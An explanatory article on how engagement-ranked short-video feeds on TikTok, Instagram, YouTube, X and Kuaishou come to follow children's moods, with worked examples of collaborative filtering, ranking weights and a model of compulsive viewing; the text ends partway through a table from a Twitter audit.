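# How engagement-ranked feeds come to match children's emotional responses

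## What is a personalised feed, and what is claimed about children's emotions?

A personalised feed is a stream of posts or videos that software selects and orders for a particular user. TikTok's For You page, Instagram's Reels and YouTube's Shorts all work this way. Suppose a 13-year-old, upset after a quarrel, is scrolling past football clips and recipes in such a feed when she reaches a video of a girl crying over a lost friendship. She watches it to the end and then watches half of it again, but does not like it, comment on it or follow the girl who made it. Over the next hour, more videos about loneliness appear. She lingers on some of those too, and by bedtime they fill a good part of the feed.

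Many parents would say that the app had found her emotional triggers, and they may be right. The phrase can mean either something that researchers can check with a few test accounts or an accusation that only a company's internal records could prove.

### What the software records

The software in the example is a recommender system, a program that selects and orders items for a particular user. Its ranking model scores the candidate videos, and the highest-scoring ones go into the feed. TikTok's introduction to its system defines the score as an estimate of how likely the user is to interact with a video. The predicted interactions include liking, sharing, commenting, following the creator, finishing the video, skipping it and watching for a certain length of time. All of these count as engagement, meaning measurable behaviour towards an item.

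A viewer presses like on purpose, but the app also records how they watch, whether or not they mean anything by it. These records are called implicit signals, and the main ones are watch time and skipping. The girl in the example gave the system a good deal of information this way without pressing anything. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, notes that TikTok tracks watch time to the millisecond, while users have no idea how long they tend to spend on a video they like. TikTok (2023), explaining how it recommends videos, gives finishing a longer video as its example of a strong indicator of interest.

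The system infers her revealed interest from such behaviour. Revealed interest is what her behaviour suggests she wants, which may differ from what she would say she wants. In Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives 2026 Summary Report* (2026), part of a study that has followed UK children over several years, several children described spending longer on short-video platforms than they had intended. A system that counts minutes treats the extra time as interest, whatever the child thinks of it later. "Interest" in this sense includes worry, disgust and being unable to look away, as well as pleasure and curiosity.

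An emotional trigger is content that reliably provokes a strong feeling in a particular person. Nothing in the ranking model has to correspond to that effect. A clip about a lost friendship can be a trigger for this girl even if the model only assigns it a high predicted watch time.

### From friends' posts to predicted videos

Feeds used to depend much more on the user's own choices. In the early 2010s, someone who opened Facebook or Instagram saw mainly posts from friends. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust case against the company that owns both apps. They spent most of the rest watching short videos from strangers, which an algorithm picks for each user. On TikTok, which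 built its service around this kind of selection, users spend more than 70% of their time on the For You page.

The court traced the change to several causes that reinforced one another. Smartphones spread, and mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Recommendation algorithms improved sharply. Friend lists became outdated as users grew older and lost touch with people they had added. People also grew reluctant to post in public and shared in private messages instead, so the apps had fewer friends' posts to show. Then TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed that didn't depend on friends. Meta responded with Reels, which it launched on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook a year later.

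The important difference for a child's emotional life online is the supply of videos. A feed limited to followed accounts can show her a run of videos about loneliness only if those accounts post them. A feed built on prediction draws on every eligible video on the platform, so on a large platform it is unlikely to run out of videos about loneliness.

Very large numbers of children use these services. In Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, 61% said they used TikTok every day and 21% said they were on it almost constantly. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, reported in *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) that 84% of UK children aged 8 to 12 had used at least one of YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat in a month. All five services set a minimum age of 13, although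 YouTube allows younger children to use supervised accounts.

Those figures count users of the apps, and some of that use is messaging. Still, children watch more than they post. According to Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), 65% of 8-to-17-year-olds on social media mainly read, watch, follow or like, while about a third say they share, comment or post. If a child rarely writes anything, a recommender system has little to use except what she watches and skips, so these implicit signals probably determine much of what appears in her feed.

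### Responding, inferring and targeting

On the mildest reading, the claim that a feed matches a child's emotional triggers means that the system responds to behaviour that emotion produces. The girl lingered because she felt sad, and her lingering raised the predicted watch time of similar videos. The system needs no concept of sadness for this. It would have reacted in much the same way if she had replayed the clip because she found it funny, or put the phone down while it looped.

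Even this reading needs separate evidence that children's feelings change what they do on the app and that the feed changes with what they do. Researchers can test the feed's response without involving children, by running scripted accounts that linger on chosen videos and recording what the feed shows next. These accounts have no feelings, so testing whether feelings change behaviour requires real children and some measure of how they feel.

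A stronger reading is that the system infers an emotional state, such as estimating that a user is probably sad tonight, and that this estimate affects what she sees. Watching the feed from outside cannot show whether this is happening, because a system that tracks only watch time might well serve her the same videos as one that estimates mood. The evidence has to come from inside the company. Useful evidence would include engineers' documents, a list of the model's inputs, or a test of whether an analyst can infer a user's mood from the numbers the model stores about her. Some cases would still be unclear, because a model can contain a pattern that rises and falls with sadness even if no engineer asked for it or named it.

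The most serious claim is that someone deliberately targets children when they feel low. Because this is a claim about intentions, it needs support from memos, sales material or testimony. The best-known example concerns advertising. In *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, BuzzFeed News reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document that *The Australian* had obtained. The document described how to work out from posts and contacts when young people felt "worthless" or "insecure", and how advertisers could reach users as young as 14 when they needed a confidence boost. Facebook replied that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that it used anonymous and aggregated data, and that nobody had ever used it to target ads.

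Taken at face value, the document is evidence that Facebook staff thought it possible to infer teenagers' moods and saw commercial uses for doing so. It is much weaker evidence about how ordinary posts are ordered in a feed, because a separate system does that for a different purpose.

Confusing these readings can mislead in either direction. If a test account lingers on sad videos and receives more of them, the result supports the claim that the feed responds to behaviour, but leaves open whether anybody intended it. A company can also truthfully deny that it detects children's emotions while its feed follows their moods quite closely, because a feed can respond to behaviour without detecting emotion.

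### Personalising, narrowing and harming

Other distinctions concern what the feed does over time and how that affects the child. Few people dispute that feeds are personalised. TikTok advertises that no two users have the same For You feed, and anyone can check this by comparing two phones.

Narrowing is a fall over time in the variety of topics or emotional tones that a user sees. Personalisation does not have to cause it. A child who likes football, baking and stand-up comedy may get a feed that is both personal and varied. TikTok acknowledges that optimising for personalisation and relevance risks "an increasingly homogenous stream of videos", and says that it mixes in other material for that reason. Measuring whether a feed has narrowed requires deciding what counts as a topic, recording the feed at more than one point and comparing the result with a baseline. It also requires asking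 what caused the narrowing, since a girl who spends a month thinking about nothing except the school play will probably see a lot of theatre, partly because of her own choices.

A record of what a feed showed a child cannot alone establish that the feed harmed them. A feed that has narrowed to videos about model railways may do no harm, while one horrifying clip in a varied feed may keep a ten-year-old awake for a week. To show that ranking causes harm, researchers need to compare the wellbeing of similar children whose feeds are ranked by different rules. Otherwise they cannot rule out that children who were already unhappy watched more unhappy videos and would have felt just as bad without them.

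People often confuse these claims in public debate. Ofcom calls personalised feeds children's "main pathway to harm online", and its evidence comes from asking children where they had come across harmful content. "Harmful content" here means categories set out in UK law, such as material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom's evidence is therefore about how children come across such material. That is a good reason for a regulator to act, since keeping material that promotes suicide away from twelve-year-olds does not require a controlled trial first. But the evidence does not measure what happened to the children afterwards, and it provides little information about videos like the one in the opening example, which no law restricts.

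### The case for personalisation and the case against it

Platforms argue that something has to decide which posts a user sees, because there are far too many to show them all. YouTube alone holds billions of videos. A feed limited to followed accounts would be empty for a newcomer, and would show a long-standing user news of people she barely remembers. Prediction also lets users find things they would not have known to search for, and TikTok adds that follower counts play no direct part in its ranking, so an unknown creator can reach an audience. A child with an unusual hobby, or a worry she is too embarrassed to mention at home, may gain a lot from this. Outside the industry, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, agrees in *Recommended Content in TikTok* that recommended videos can support learning, exploration and mental health, but warns that they can also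 spread confusing guidance and misinformation. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked teenagers why they use TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, they widely cited entertainment and connection, though this does not show that they prefer one way of ordering a feed.

In the Meta case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted a version of this argument. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, had argued that Meta made its apps worse by neglecting friends' posts, which users said in surveys they wanted more of. The judge preferred to go by users' behaviour, and on this view Meta was simply "giving its customers what they want". Instagram users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app than a control group from whom Meta withheld it.

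That reasoning was enough to reject the agency's claim, but it is limited as evidence about children. The court was deciding whether Meta held a monopoly, not whether its products were good for young users. Its evidence also rests on time spent, the measure whose meaning is in question. The experiment clearly shows that Reels holds people's attention, but concluding that they want it requires accepting revealed interest as the standard of what people want. That standard fits poorly with a child who meant to stop an hour ago.

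The University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* draws on interviews with 27 UK adolescents aged 14 to 19 about their actual TikTok and Instagram feeds. It argues that recommender systems treat engagement as interest even when a teenager has commented only to disagree. It also argues that repetition often matters more than any single post, so material that was comforting at first can become a burden when it keeps appearing. Such interviews are good evidence of how young people experience their feeds, but they cannot show what the ranking model was doing or how the same teenagers would have felt with a different one.

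Meta's business model adds to the disagreement. The company earns its revenue from advertising, and the court found that it aims to maximise the time people spend in its apps. The judge saw no conflict in that, since a company has no reason to push content that drives its users away. The Bristol researchers, by contrast, see systems that put engagement ahead of wellbeing. Both can be right about different videos. A boring clip and an upsetting one may be equally bad for a child's evening, but only the boring one is likely to make her close the app.

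The two sides also disagree about who chooses what a child sees. TikTok tells users that their feed is "powered by your feedback" and offers tools for changing it, including a "Not interested" button, keyword filters and a way to restart the feed. Ofcom says that when harmful content reaches a child through recommendation, "it is not by the choice of the child". The University of Bristol interviewees often understood how the algorithms worked but still found that "Not interested" did little and that upsetting material gradually returned. Part of the difficulty is that to use a filter, a child has to notice a pattern, decide that she dislikes it and look for the setting, whereas she only has to watch to keep the pattern going.

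## How does a ranking model choose the next video?

A child who only watches keeps the pattern going because the app uses each view to choose the next video. The app first logs what the user did with the last video. A fast search then retrieves candidates from all the platform's videos, and a slower, more accurate model scores each one. Another step reorders the best candidates for variety and safety. The app displays the result and logs the response, and the company uses those logs to retrain its models.

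Engineers divide the work between a fast search and a slow model because there are too many videos for any company to run the slow model on all of them each time a child swipes. TikTok told a court that people in the United States uploaded more than 7 billion videos in 2025 alone, as Rijo (2026) reported in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*.

TikTok also described its feed in that lawsuit, a challenge to a California law on children's feeds. Judge Edward Davila summarised the description, along with those of Meta and YouTube, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). TikTok said that it moderates videos first, and that a video that breaks the Community Guidelines does not enter the pool for the For You page. The recommendation system then scores and ranks the eligible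 videos to find those that "would be most interesting and informative to that person". Meta and YouTube described a similar order of steps. All three companies wanted to persuade the judge that their feeds express editorial judgement, so they had reason to emphasise the human choices involved. That motive gives little reason to doubt the order of the steps, which also resembles the order in the ranking code that X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published.

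### From the log to a shortlist

Each log entry records a user, a video and what happened, such as the girl replaying the clip about a lost friendship in the opening example. TikTok gives viewing time more weight than a like, according to *Clean your feed* (Axios, 2026).

X's code is the most detailed public example of how a ranking model chooses the next video. The company released it in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*, and expanded it in May. X was not one of the five apps in Ofcom's figures on younger children, but its design is probably similar to theirs. Meta told the California court that its own prediction models are similar to those "used in recommender systems across the industry".

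For each request, X collects candidates from two places. A component called Thunder holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches posts from the whole platform. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Phoenix is the part that could find a stranger's video for a girl who follows nobody, by comparing lists of numbers.

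### How other viewers' behaviour predicts hers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item. The system sets these numbers so that a user and an item that match well get a high score. The classic method, collaborative filtering, derives the numbers entirely from records of who watched what. It predicts a user's response to an item from the responses of users with similar behaviour.

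The standard textbook method is matrix factorisation. It starts with a table that has a row for every user and a column for every video, in which each cell holds the share of the video that the user watched. Nearly all the cells are empty, because no user has watched more than a small fraction of the videos. To estimate the missing values, matrix factorisation gives every user and every video a short list of numbers. It predicts each cell from the dot product of the user's list and the video's list, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results.

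An invented case with three viewers and three videos is small enough to solve by hand.

| Viewer | Football clip | Lost-friend clip | New-school clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Cara | 0.20 | 0.80 | not yet seen |

Let the football clip have the embedding (1, 0) and the lost-friend clip (0, 1). Each viewer's first two cells then give that viewer's embedding directly, so Amy is (0.1, 0.9), Ben is (0.9, 0.2) and Cara is (0.2, 0.8). The new-school clip needs two numbers, *a* and *b*, that reproduce what Amy and Ben did with it:

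0.1*a* + 0.9*b* = 0.82

0.9*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.27

The solution is *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, so Cara's predicted response is (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.74. The model predicts that she will watch about three quarters of a video she has never seen, because her viewing resembles Amy's and Amy watched most of it. This prediction doesn't require any information about the video's subject.

Real data never fit this neatly. With millions of users, the software looks for the embeddings that make the overall error as small as possible, typically by minimising

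Σ (*r*<sub>ui</sub> − *p*<sub>u</sub> · *q*<sub>i</sub>)² + λ (Σ ‖*p*<sub>u</sub>‖² + Σ ‖*q*<sub>i</sub>‖²)

Here *r*<sub>ui</sub> is the response of user *u* to video *i*, and *p*<sub>u</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are their embeddings. The first sum covers only the cells that contain data. The rest is a penalty that discourages extreme numbers for somebody who has watched only a few videos, and the engineers choose its strength, λ. Real embeddings are much longer than two numbers, and those in a small demonstration model that X released have 256.

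Nobody labels these numbers. In the table, the second number is high for two sad clips and for the viewers who finish them, but the software would have computed the same values for clips about any other subject if the viewing records had been the same.

Phoenix uses the same dot product, but it computes the embeddings differently. A neural network, which X calls the user tower, produces an embedding from the user's details and engagement history. Another network, the candidate tower, produces one for each post, and the search returns the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's. Because the girl's embedding depends on her history, an hour of lingering on sad clips can change her shortlist before anybody retrains the model.

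### A new account

When a child opens an account, the system has no viewing history for her, which engineers call the cold-start problem. A service can begin with videos that are popular in her country, ask her to pick a few interests, or use details such as her age and language to show her what similar users watched. Long questionnaires discourage people from signing up, and a feed that learns from watch time hardly needs one.

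A single viewing can noticeably change the predictions for a new account, as the invented table shows. Suppose the account starts at (0.5, 0.5), which gives a predicted response of 0.5 for the football, lost-friend and new-school clips. The app shows the new-school clip and the child watches all of it, which counts as 1, so the error is 0.5. A common training rule moves the user's embedding in the direction of the video's embedding, in proportion to the error. With a step size of 0.5, the rule adds 0.25 times the video's numbers to the user's numbers, which moves the account to (0.525, 0.725). The prediction for the lost-friend clip rises to about 0.73, while the one for the football clip barely changes. The step size in this example is deliberately large, but a child can easily give a short-video feed dozens of responses in an hour.

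If the app showed only popular videos, it would never detect that a child likes beekeeping. Recommender systems therefore use exploration, showing items outside a user's known interests and recording how the user responds. Nearly every video shown to a new account is exploration.

New videos have a cold-start problem too, since nobody has watched them yet. A platform can try one on a small audience, or compare its contents with those of older videos. Finding the right audience can greatly increase a video's views. Brian Firebaugh, a Texas cattle rancher, said in a declaration in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) that his videos sometimes drew millions of views on TikTok and only a few hundred on other platforms. Firebaugh was fighting a law that threatened to ban the app, so he had reason to praise it. He also had far more followers there than anywhere else.

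### Turning predictions into one score

After retrieval, a larger model predicts several behaviours at once for each video on the shortlist, an approach known as multi-task prediction. Meta told the California court that its predictions include p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion), where p is the probability of the event in brackets. The model in X's code predicts 15 behaviours, including liking, replying, sharing and "dwell", which is staying on a post. Four of the 15 signal displeasure: pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking them and reporting the post. When a model predicts behaviours together, what it learns from plentiful data on views can improve its predictions of rarer behaviours such as commenting.

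To put videos in order, the system has to turn the fifteen probabilities into a ranking score for each video. It does this with a value model, a formula that weights each predicted behaviour and combines them.

The best-known value model is one that TikTok used, at least in outline, in 2021. Ben Smith of the *New York Times* obtained an internal document that came from TikTok's engineering team in Beijing, according to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*. Gizmodo reproduced its formula, which in tidier notation is:

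score = P<sub>like</sub> × V<sub>like</sub> + P<sub>comment</sub> × V<sub>comment</sub> + E<sub>playtime</sub> × V<sub>playtime</sub> + P<sub>play</sub> × V<sub>play</sub>

Smith's report did not define the symbols. *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets P as a predicted probability, E as estimated viewing time and V as probably the value that the company puts on each behaviour. On that reading, the score estimates how much showing this video to this user is worth to TikTok. Gizmodo took playtime to mean the length of the video, which fits less well with the E, since a platform knows how long its videos are and doesn't need to estimate it.

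The document called the equation "highly simplified", and after five years it is outdated, but its general form has lasted. X's 2026 code also multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds the results, and the companies' declarations to the California court describe predictions that feed into a single ranking score.

To see what the weights do, suppose a platform gives 10 points per expected like and 0.1 points per expected second of viewing, and ignores everything else. Its model makes these predictions for two clips.

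| Clip | Probability of a like | Expected seconds | Points from likes | Points from viewing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.08 | 9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Sad | 0.02 | 21 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

This user is four times as likely to like the football clip, but the sad clip ranks higher because the model predicts she will watch it 12 seconds longer.

It also wins because somebody decided that a like was worth 100 seconds of viewing. If the platform raised the like weight from 10 to 20, both clips would score 2.5, and any higher weight would put football first. Neither the child nor the model's predictions about her would have changed. A company can therefore express its priorities directly through the weights. Smith reports in *How TikTok reads your mind* that the leaked document listed four goals for the algorithm: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform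 value". These can conflict, and a value model has to resolve any conflicts between them.

Predicted displeasure can also change the order. Suppose the platform subtracts 20 points per expected press of "not interested", and the model puts the probability of a press at 0.05 for the sad clip and 0.01 for football. The sad clip's score falls to 1.3 and football's to 1.5, which puts football ahead. The weights Twitter published in 2023 gave predicted negative feedback a large role, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* welcomed this because it let users improve their feeds by marking what they disliked. The weight has little effect on the feed of a girl who never presses anything, unless something else leads the model to predict a press.

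### Variety, safety and display

X's ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a post gets the same score in any batch and the system can reuse that score. But ten videos about loneliness can then all score highly and reach the top of the list together, so a later step has to spread them out.

X lowers the scores of repeated posts from the same author, but this would not affect ten sad posts from ten different strangers. In a company blog post quoted in the Tom's Guide article *TikTok just made a huge change to its For You feed*, TikTok said it was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. It said one such video might be fine, but several could be "problematic if viewed in clusters". It also wanted to detect when its system was recommending only very limited types of content, such as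 videos about loneliness or weight loss. Any such step requires some way to recognise sad videos, even if the ranking model itself has none.

Safety checks can come at several points. Moderation narrows the pool of candidates at the start, where Meta described rules that filter out "problematic items" such as sexual images. X runs another check after ranking, for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. These checks miss some content. Judge Davila observed, citing California's brief, that the platforms' own standards condemn content that encourages self-harm but that their recommender systems may promote it anyway. A video that gets past moderation is ranked like any other, and it may do well if people watch it for a long time.

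The app then shows the top-ranked videos. This also limits what the company can learn, because the log contains responses only to videos that the app showed. If the girl would have loved a clip about pottery but the app never showed her one, the log contains no sign of that interest. Over many rounds, such gaps may help to narrow a feed.

### How quickly the feed learns

A feed can respond to a child before its model is retrained. Her latest views are added to her history, and a model that takes this history as input can make different predictions at the next request. Retraining has a more lasting effect because it changes the model's parameters, so her behaviour also affects its predictions for other people.

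Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, argued for updating models quickly in *Monolith* (2022), a paper about a recommendation system they had put into production. Monolith learned from new behaviour as it came in, and regularly copied the updated numbers to the machines that answer users' requests. The engineers concluded that the interval between copies "should be as short as possible" for the best performance. To shorten it, they let different parts of the model run on slightly different versions, which saved network capacity, and accepted a less reliable back-up of the training machines.

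The ByteDance engineers also gave every user and video its own embedding. Recommender systems often save memory by assigning users and videos to a limited number of slots, so two unrelated users may share one. The engineers found that avoiding such collisions was essential to the model's quality. X instead looks up each embedding through several assignment rules, so two users are unlikely to share all of their slots.

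*Monolith* is good evidence that ByteDance's engineers valued speed, but weaker evidence of which system runs the For You page in late 2026, because recommender design has changed a great deal since the paper was published.

### Viewing as a sequence

The main change has been to borrow from language models. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, and a sequence-based recommender predicts a user's next action from her earlier ones, so the order of those actions can affect the prediction. A girl who replays a sad clip, skips two comedy clips and replays another sad one leaves a different sequence from a girl who watches the sad clips first and then settles into comedy. Matrix factorisation misses that difference because its table doesn't record the order in which clips were watched.

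In 2024, Meta's engineers published an influential ranking design, the hierarchical sequential transduction unit (HSTU), which treats a user's history of items and actions as one long sequence. X's ranking model follows the same general idea. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and its code derives from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. X reports that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, meaning inputs designed by engineers, such as a count of the sports videos someone watched this week. The transformer instead learns what is relevant from the sequence of engagements. If a pattern in late-night viewing helps predict the next view, the model can use it without an engineer having to look for it.

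Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, replaced separate retrieval and ranking steps with a single generative model, described in *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The model's encoder processes the user's history, and its decoder produces a whole list of videos for the session instead of scoring candidates one at a time, as older systems did.

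In a further stage of training, a separate reward model rates the lists that OneRec generates, according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025). The engineers use those ratings to build examples of better and worse lists, and then train OneRec to make the better ones more likely. This technique, direct preference optimisation, also came from work on language models.

Deng and colleagues found that OneRec increased watch time on Kuaishou by 1.6%, which they considered a substantial improvement. In the later *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou's engineers described a version that handled a quarter of all requests. It raised time spent in the main app by 0.54% and in a lighter one by 1.24%. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* puts OneRec's running cost at 10.6% of the older pipeline's.

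Kuaishou's engineers thus judged the new architecture by time spent, as they might have judged the old one. For an outsider, the bigger difference is that the company's priorities are harder to inspect. In a traditional value model they are a short list of weights, which a regulator could read quickly if the company handed it over. In a design like OneRec's, at least some of them are inside a reward model, and a regulator would have to run tests to find out which kinds of videos it scores highly.

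The approach is spreading. *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026) cites versions of OneRec for live-streaming and shopping, and one that reasons in text before it recommends. *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) is about ByteDance's sister app to TikTok in China, but it covers how the app selects advertisements, not ordinary videos.

### Models that read the video itself

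Collaborative filtering can match a sad video to a sad viewer without processing the video itself. Companies increasingly also have models that process a video's frames, sound and text. Kuaishou has developed Keye-VL, a model that takes in both images and words, and its engineers have published work on using such information in recommendations. The May 2026 release from X includes Grox, a service that sorts posts into categories, detects spam, helps to enforce the platform's rules and computes embeddings from the content of posts. These models are most useful for new videos, because a platform can show a clip about a lost friendship to likely viewers within moments of its upload, before anyone has watched it.

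There is a dispute over how much TikTok's ranking depends on the content of videos. Illinois alleges that the ranking uses only the history of interactions between users and videos, not features of the videos themselves, as Zhao explains in *TikTok After Moody*. Judge Davila similarly described the algorithms of all three companies before him as "divorced from any understanding of the underlying content".

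Neither statement settles the technical question. Illinois's is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the judge was deciding, at an early stage, whether the feeds count as the companies' own speech. TikTok's plan to break up clusters of videos about sadness or breakups suggests that it can sort videos by theme somewhere in its pipeline. Both accounts could be true if the ranking model relied on behaviour and a separate classifier kept the feed varied.

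### What the companies keep secret

The general design of these systems is fairly well known. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the leaked TikTok document, found that it gave little detail about how the predictions work and called the engine it described "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". In comments included in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021), he attributed TikTok's advantage to huge amounts of data and to highly engaged users who are happy to let an algorithm choose for them.

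Outsiders mostly lack the specifics, and the weights are the clearest example. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, X's January 2026 release appeared to omit the weights and information about the training data. The May documentation gives the scoring formula with symbols in place of the numbers. It comes with a scaled-down trained model that anyone can run, but this model will not reproduce a real user's feed. Even published weights go out of date because platforms adjust them often. Twitter had already changed its 2023 list once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute analysed it.

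Publishing code also reveals less than it used to. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, pointed out that certain political preferences were visible in earlier versions of Twitter's code, whereas any such preferences would now be inside the trained model. He argues that a model trained on likes, replies and reposts will learn to favour angry posts, because they attract so many of these responses. Testing this prediction would require the production model or a careful experiment on the live feed.

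TikTok has disclosed less than X. Zhao notes that it has not publicly described its algorithm in detail, and its account to the California court gives the order of the steps but not the numbers used to choose between videos. The most useful missing facts for a parent would be how many seconds of viewing count as much as a like on a 13-year-old's account, whether that number is the same for adults, and how many sad videos in a row it takes before the variety step takes effect.

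## How can a model that predicts behaviour end up matching feelings?

TikTok's leaked formula had terms for likes, comments and viewing time but none for sadness, and X's published model predicts 15 things, all of them behaviours. A feed ranked this way can still follow a child's mood, because moods change what people do on an app.

### From a feeling to a feed

In the opening example, the girl's low mood leads her to replay half of the lost-friend clip, and perhaps also to open the app at one in the morning. The app logs the replay and the time. Many people who replayed that clip also finished videos about starting at a new school or eating lunch alone, so the ranking model predicts a long watch time for those videos, and they move up her feed. If she watches them too, the model's predicted watch times for similar videos rise again.

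An invented example shows how closely replaying a clip can track a mood. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers see the lost-friend clip one evening and 200 of them feel low. If 30% of the low teenagers and 5% of the others replay it, that makes 60 low teenagers and 40 others. So 60% of those who replay the clip feel low, compared with 20% of everyone who sees it.

Now suppose that 70% of the teenagers who feel low would finish the new-school clip, but only 30% of the others would. The finishing rate is then 38% for the whole group and 54% for those who replayed the first clip. The ranking model needs only the 38% and 54% figures, and it can learn both from the log without any record of who felt low. If replays of a second sad clip follow the same pattern, and mood is the only link between the clips, then 90% of the teenagers who replay both feel low, and the predicted finishing rate rises to 66%.

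In this example, mood is what statisticians call a latent variable, an unrecorded cause that makes several recorded behaviours rise and fall together. A model that predicts the behaviours well will often track the cause too.

The match can also fail. Of the 100 teenagers who get more sad videos after one replay, 40 weren't feeling low. A child who puts her phone down when she is upset gives the system no behaviour to learn from. A bad mood may also last only an evening while the replays stay in a child's history, so she may wake up cheerful and find a feed that still fits the night before.

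The limited evidence on the first step, from feeling to behaviour, comes mostly from adults. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) traces concern about platforms' incentives to social psychology research that found negative events and emotions affect people disproportionately. This general finding makes it plausible that a sad clip holds a sad teenager's attention, but it does not measure how often that happens or how long it lasts.

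### Why watching more may not mean wanting more

Watch time is a poor measure of whether a feed that follows a child's mood is giving her what she wants. A lonely child may be glad to hear from other lonely people, but she would watch for about as long if she were not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may love them and want the bowl refilled, or he may hope the host will move it out of reach. The host cannot tell which is true just from how many crisps he ate.

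Their mathematical model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the video in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of a video to System 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
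- *q* is the probability, after each video, that System 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that a video grips System 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The session then has two parts. In the first, System 2 is enjoying itself. This part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and each is worth *v* − *W*. Then System 2 has had enough, but the user stays until a video fails to grip System 1. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, each of which costs her *W* because she would rather be elsewhere. Adding the two parts gives

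expected videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected net benefit is negative, System 2 decides not to open the app. The table shows the calculation for four feeds, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More lasting interest | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
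| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of 20 videos, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other eliminates it. A company that measures only session length would count both feeds as equally successful.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. If the feed became any more moreish, she would quit, so the company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. They also consider a more realistic case, in which gripping videos are more enjoyable too. If *v* rises from 2 towards 2.4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, with *q* still at 0.90, the user's benefit peaks at *p* = 0.5, but sessions keep getting longer until *p* reaches about 0.93. Up to *p* = 0.5, a company that increases engagement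 by raising *p* also helps its users.

The platform in this model aims to make its users happy and goes wrong only because it treats what they do as a record of what they want. One argument in the Meta antitrust case was that a company has no reason to push content that drives its users away. In this model, that incentive protects the user only from a feed that is worse for her than no feed at all.

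The model is theoretical and leaves a lot out. Real platforms have data on more than session length, and their feeds adapt during a session, which the model's feed does not. The model also assumes that users can accurately judge what a visit will be worth to them, which is hard for a 13-year-old. If she expects more from the app than she gets, she may keep going back long after the model's user would quit.

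We also can't tell from the model which videos are the crisps, and the answer may change as similar videos keep appearing, as it did for the Bristol interviewees.

### What an audit of Twitter found

To find out whether engagement and preference differ, researchers have to ask people about the posts a ranking model picked for them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 adults in the United States who used the platform at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

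Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their personalised timeline and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author was, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

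The table shows the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings of chronological tweets were spread. Positive numbers mean the personalised timeline scored higher.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 | – |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 | – |
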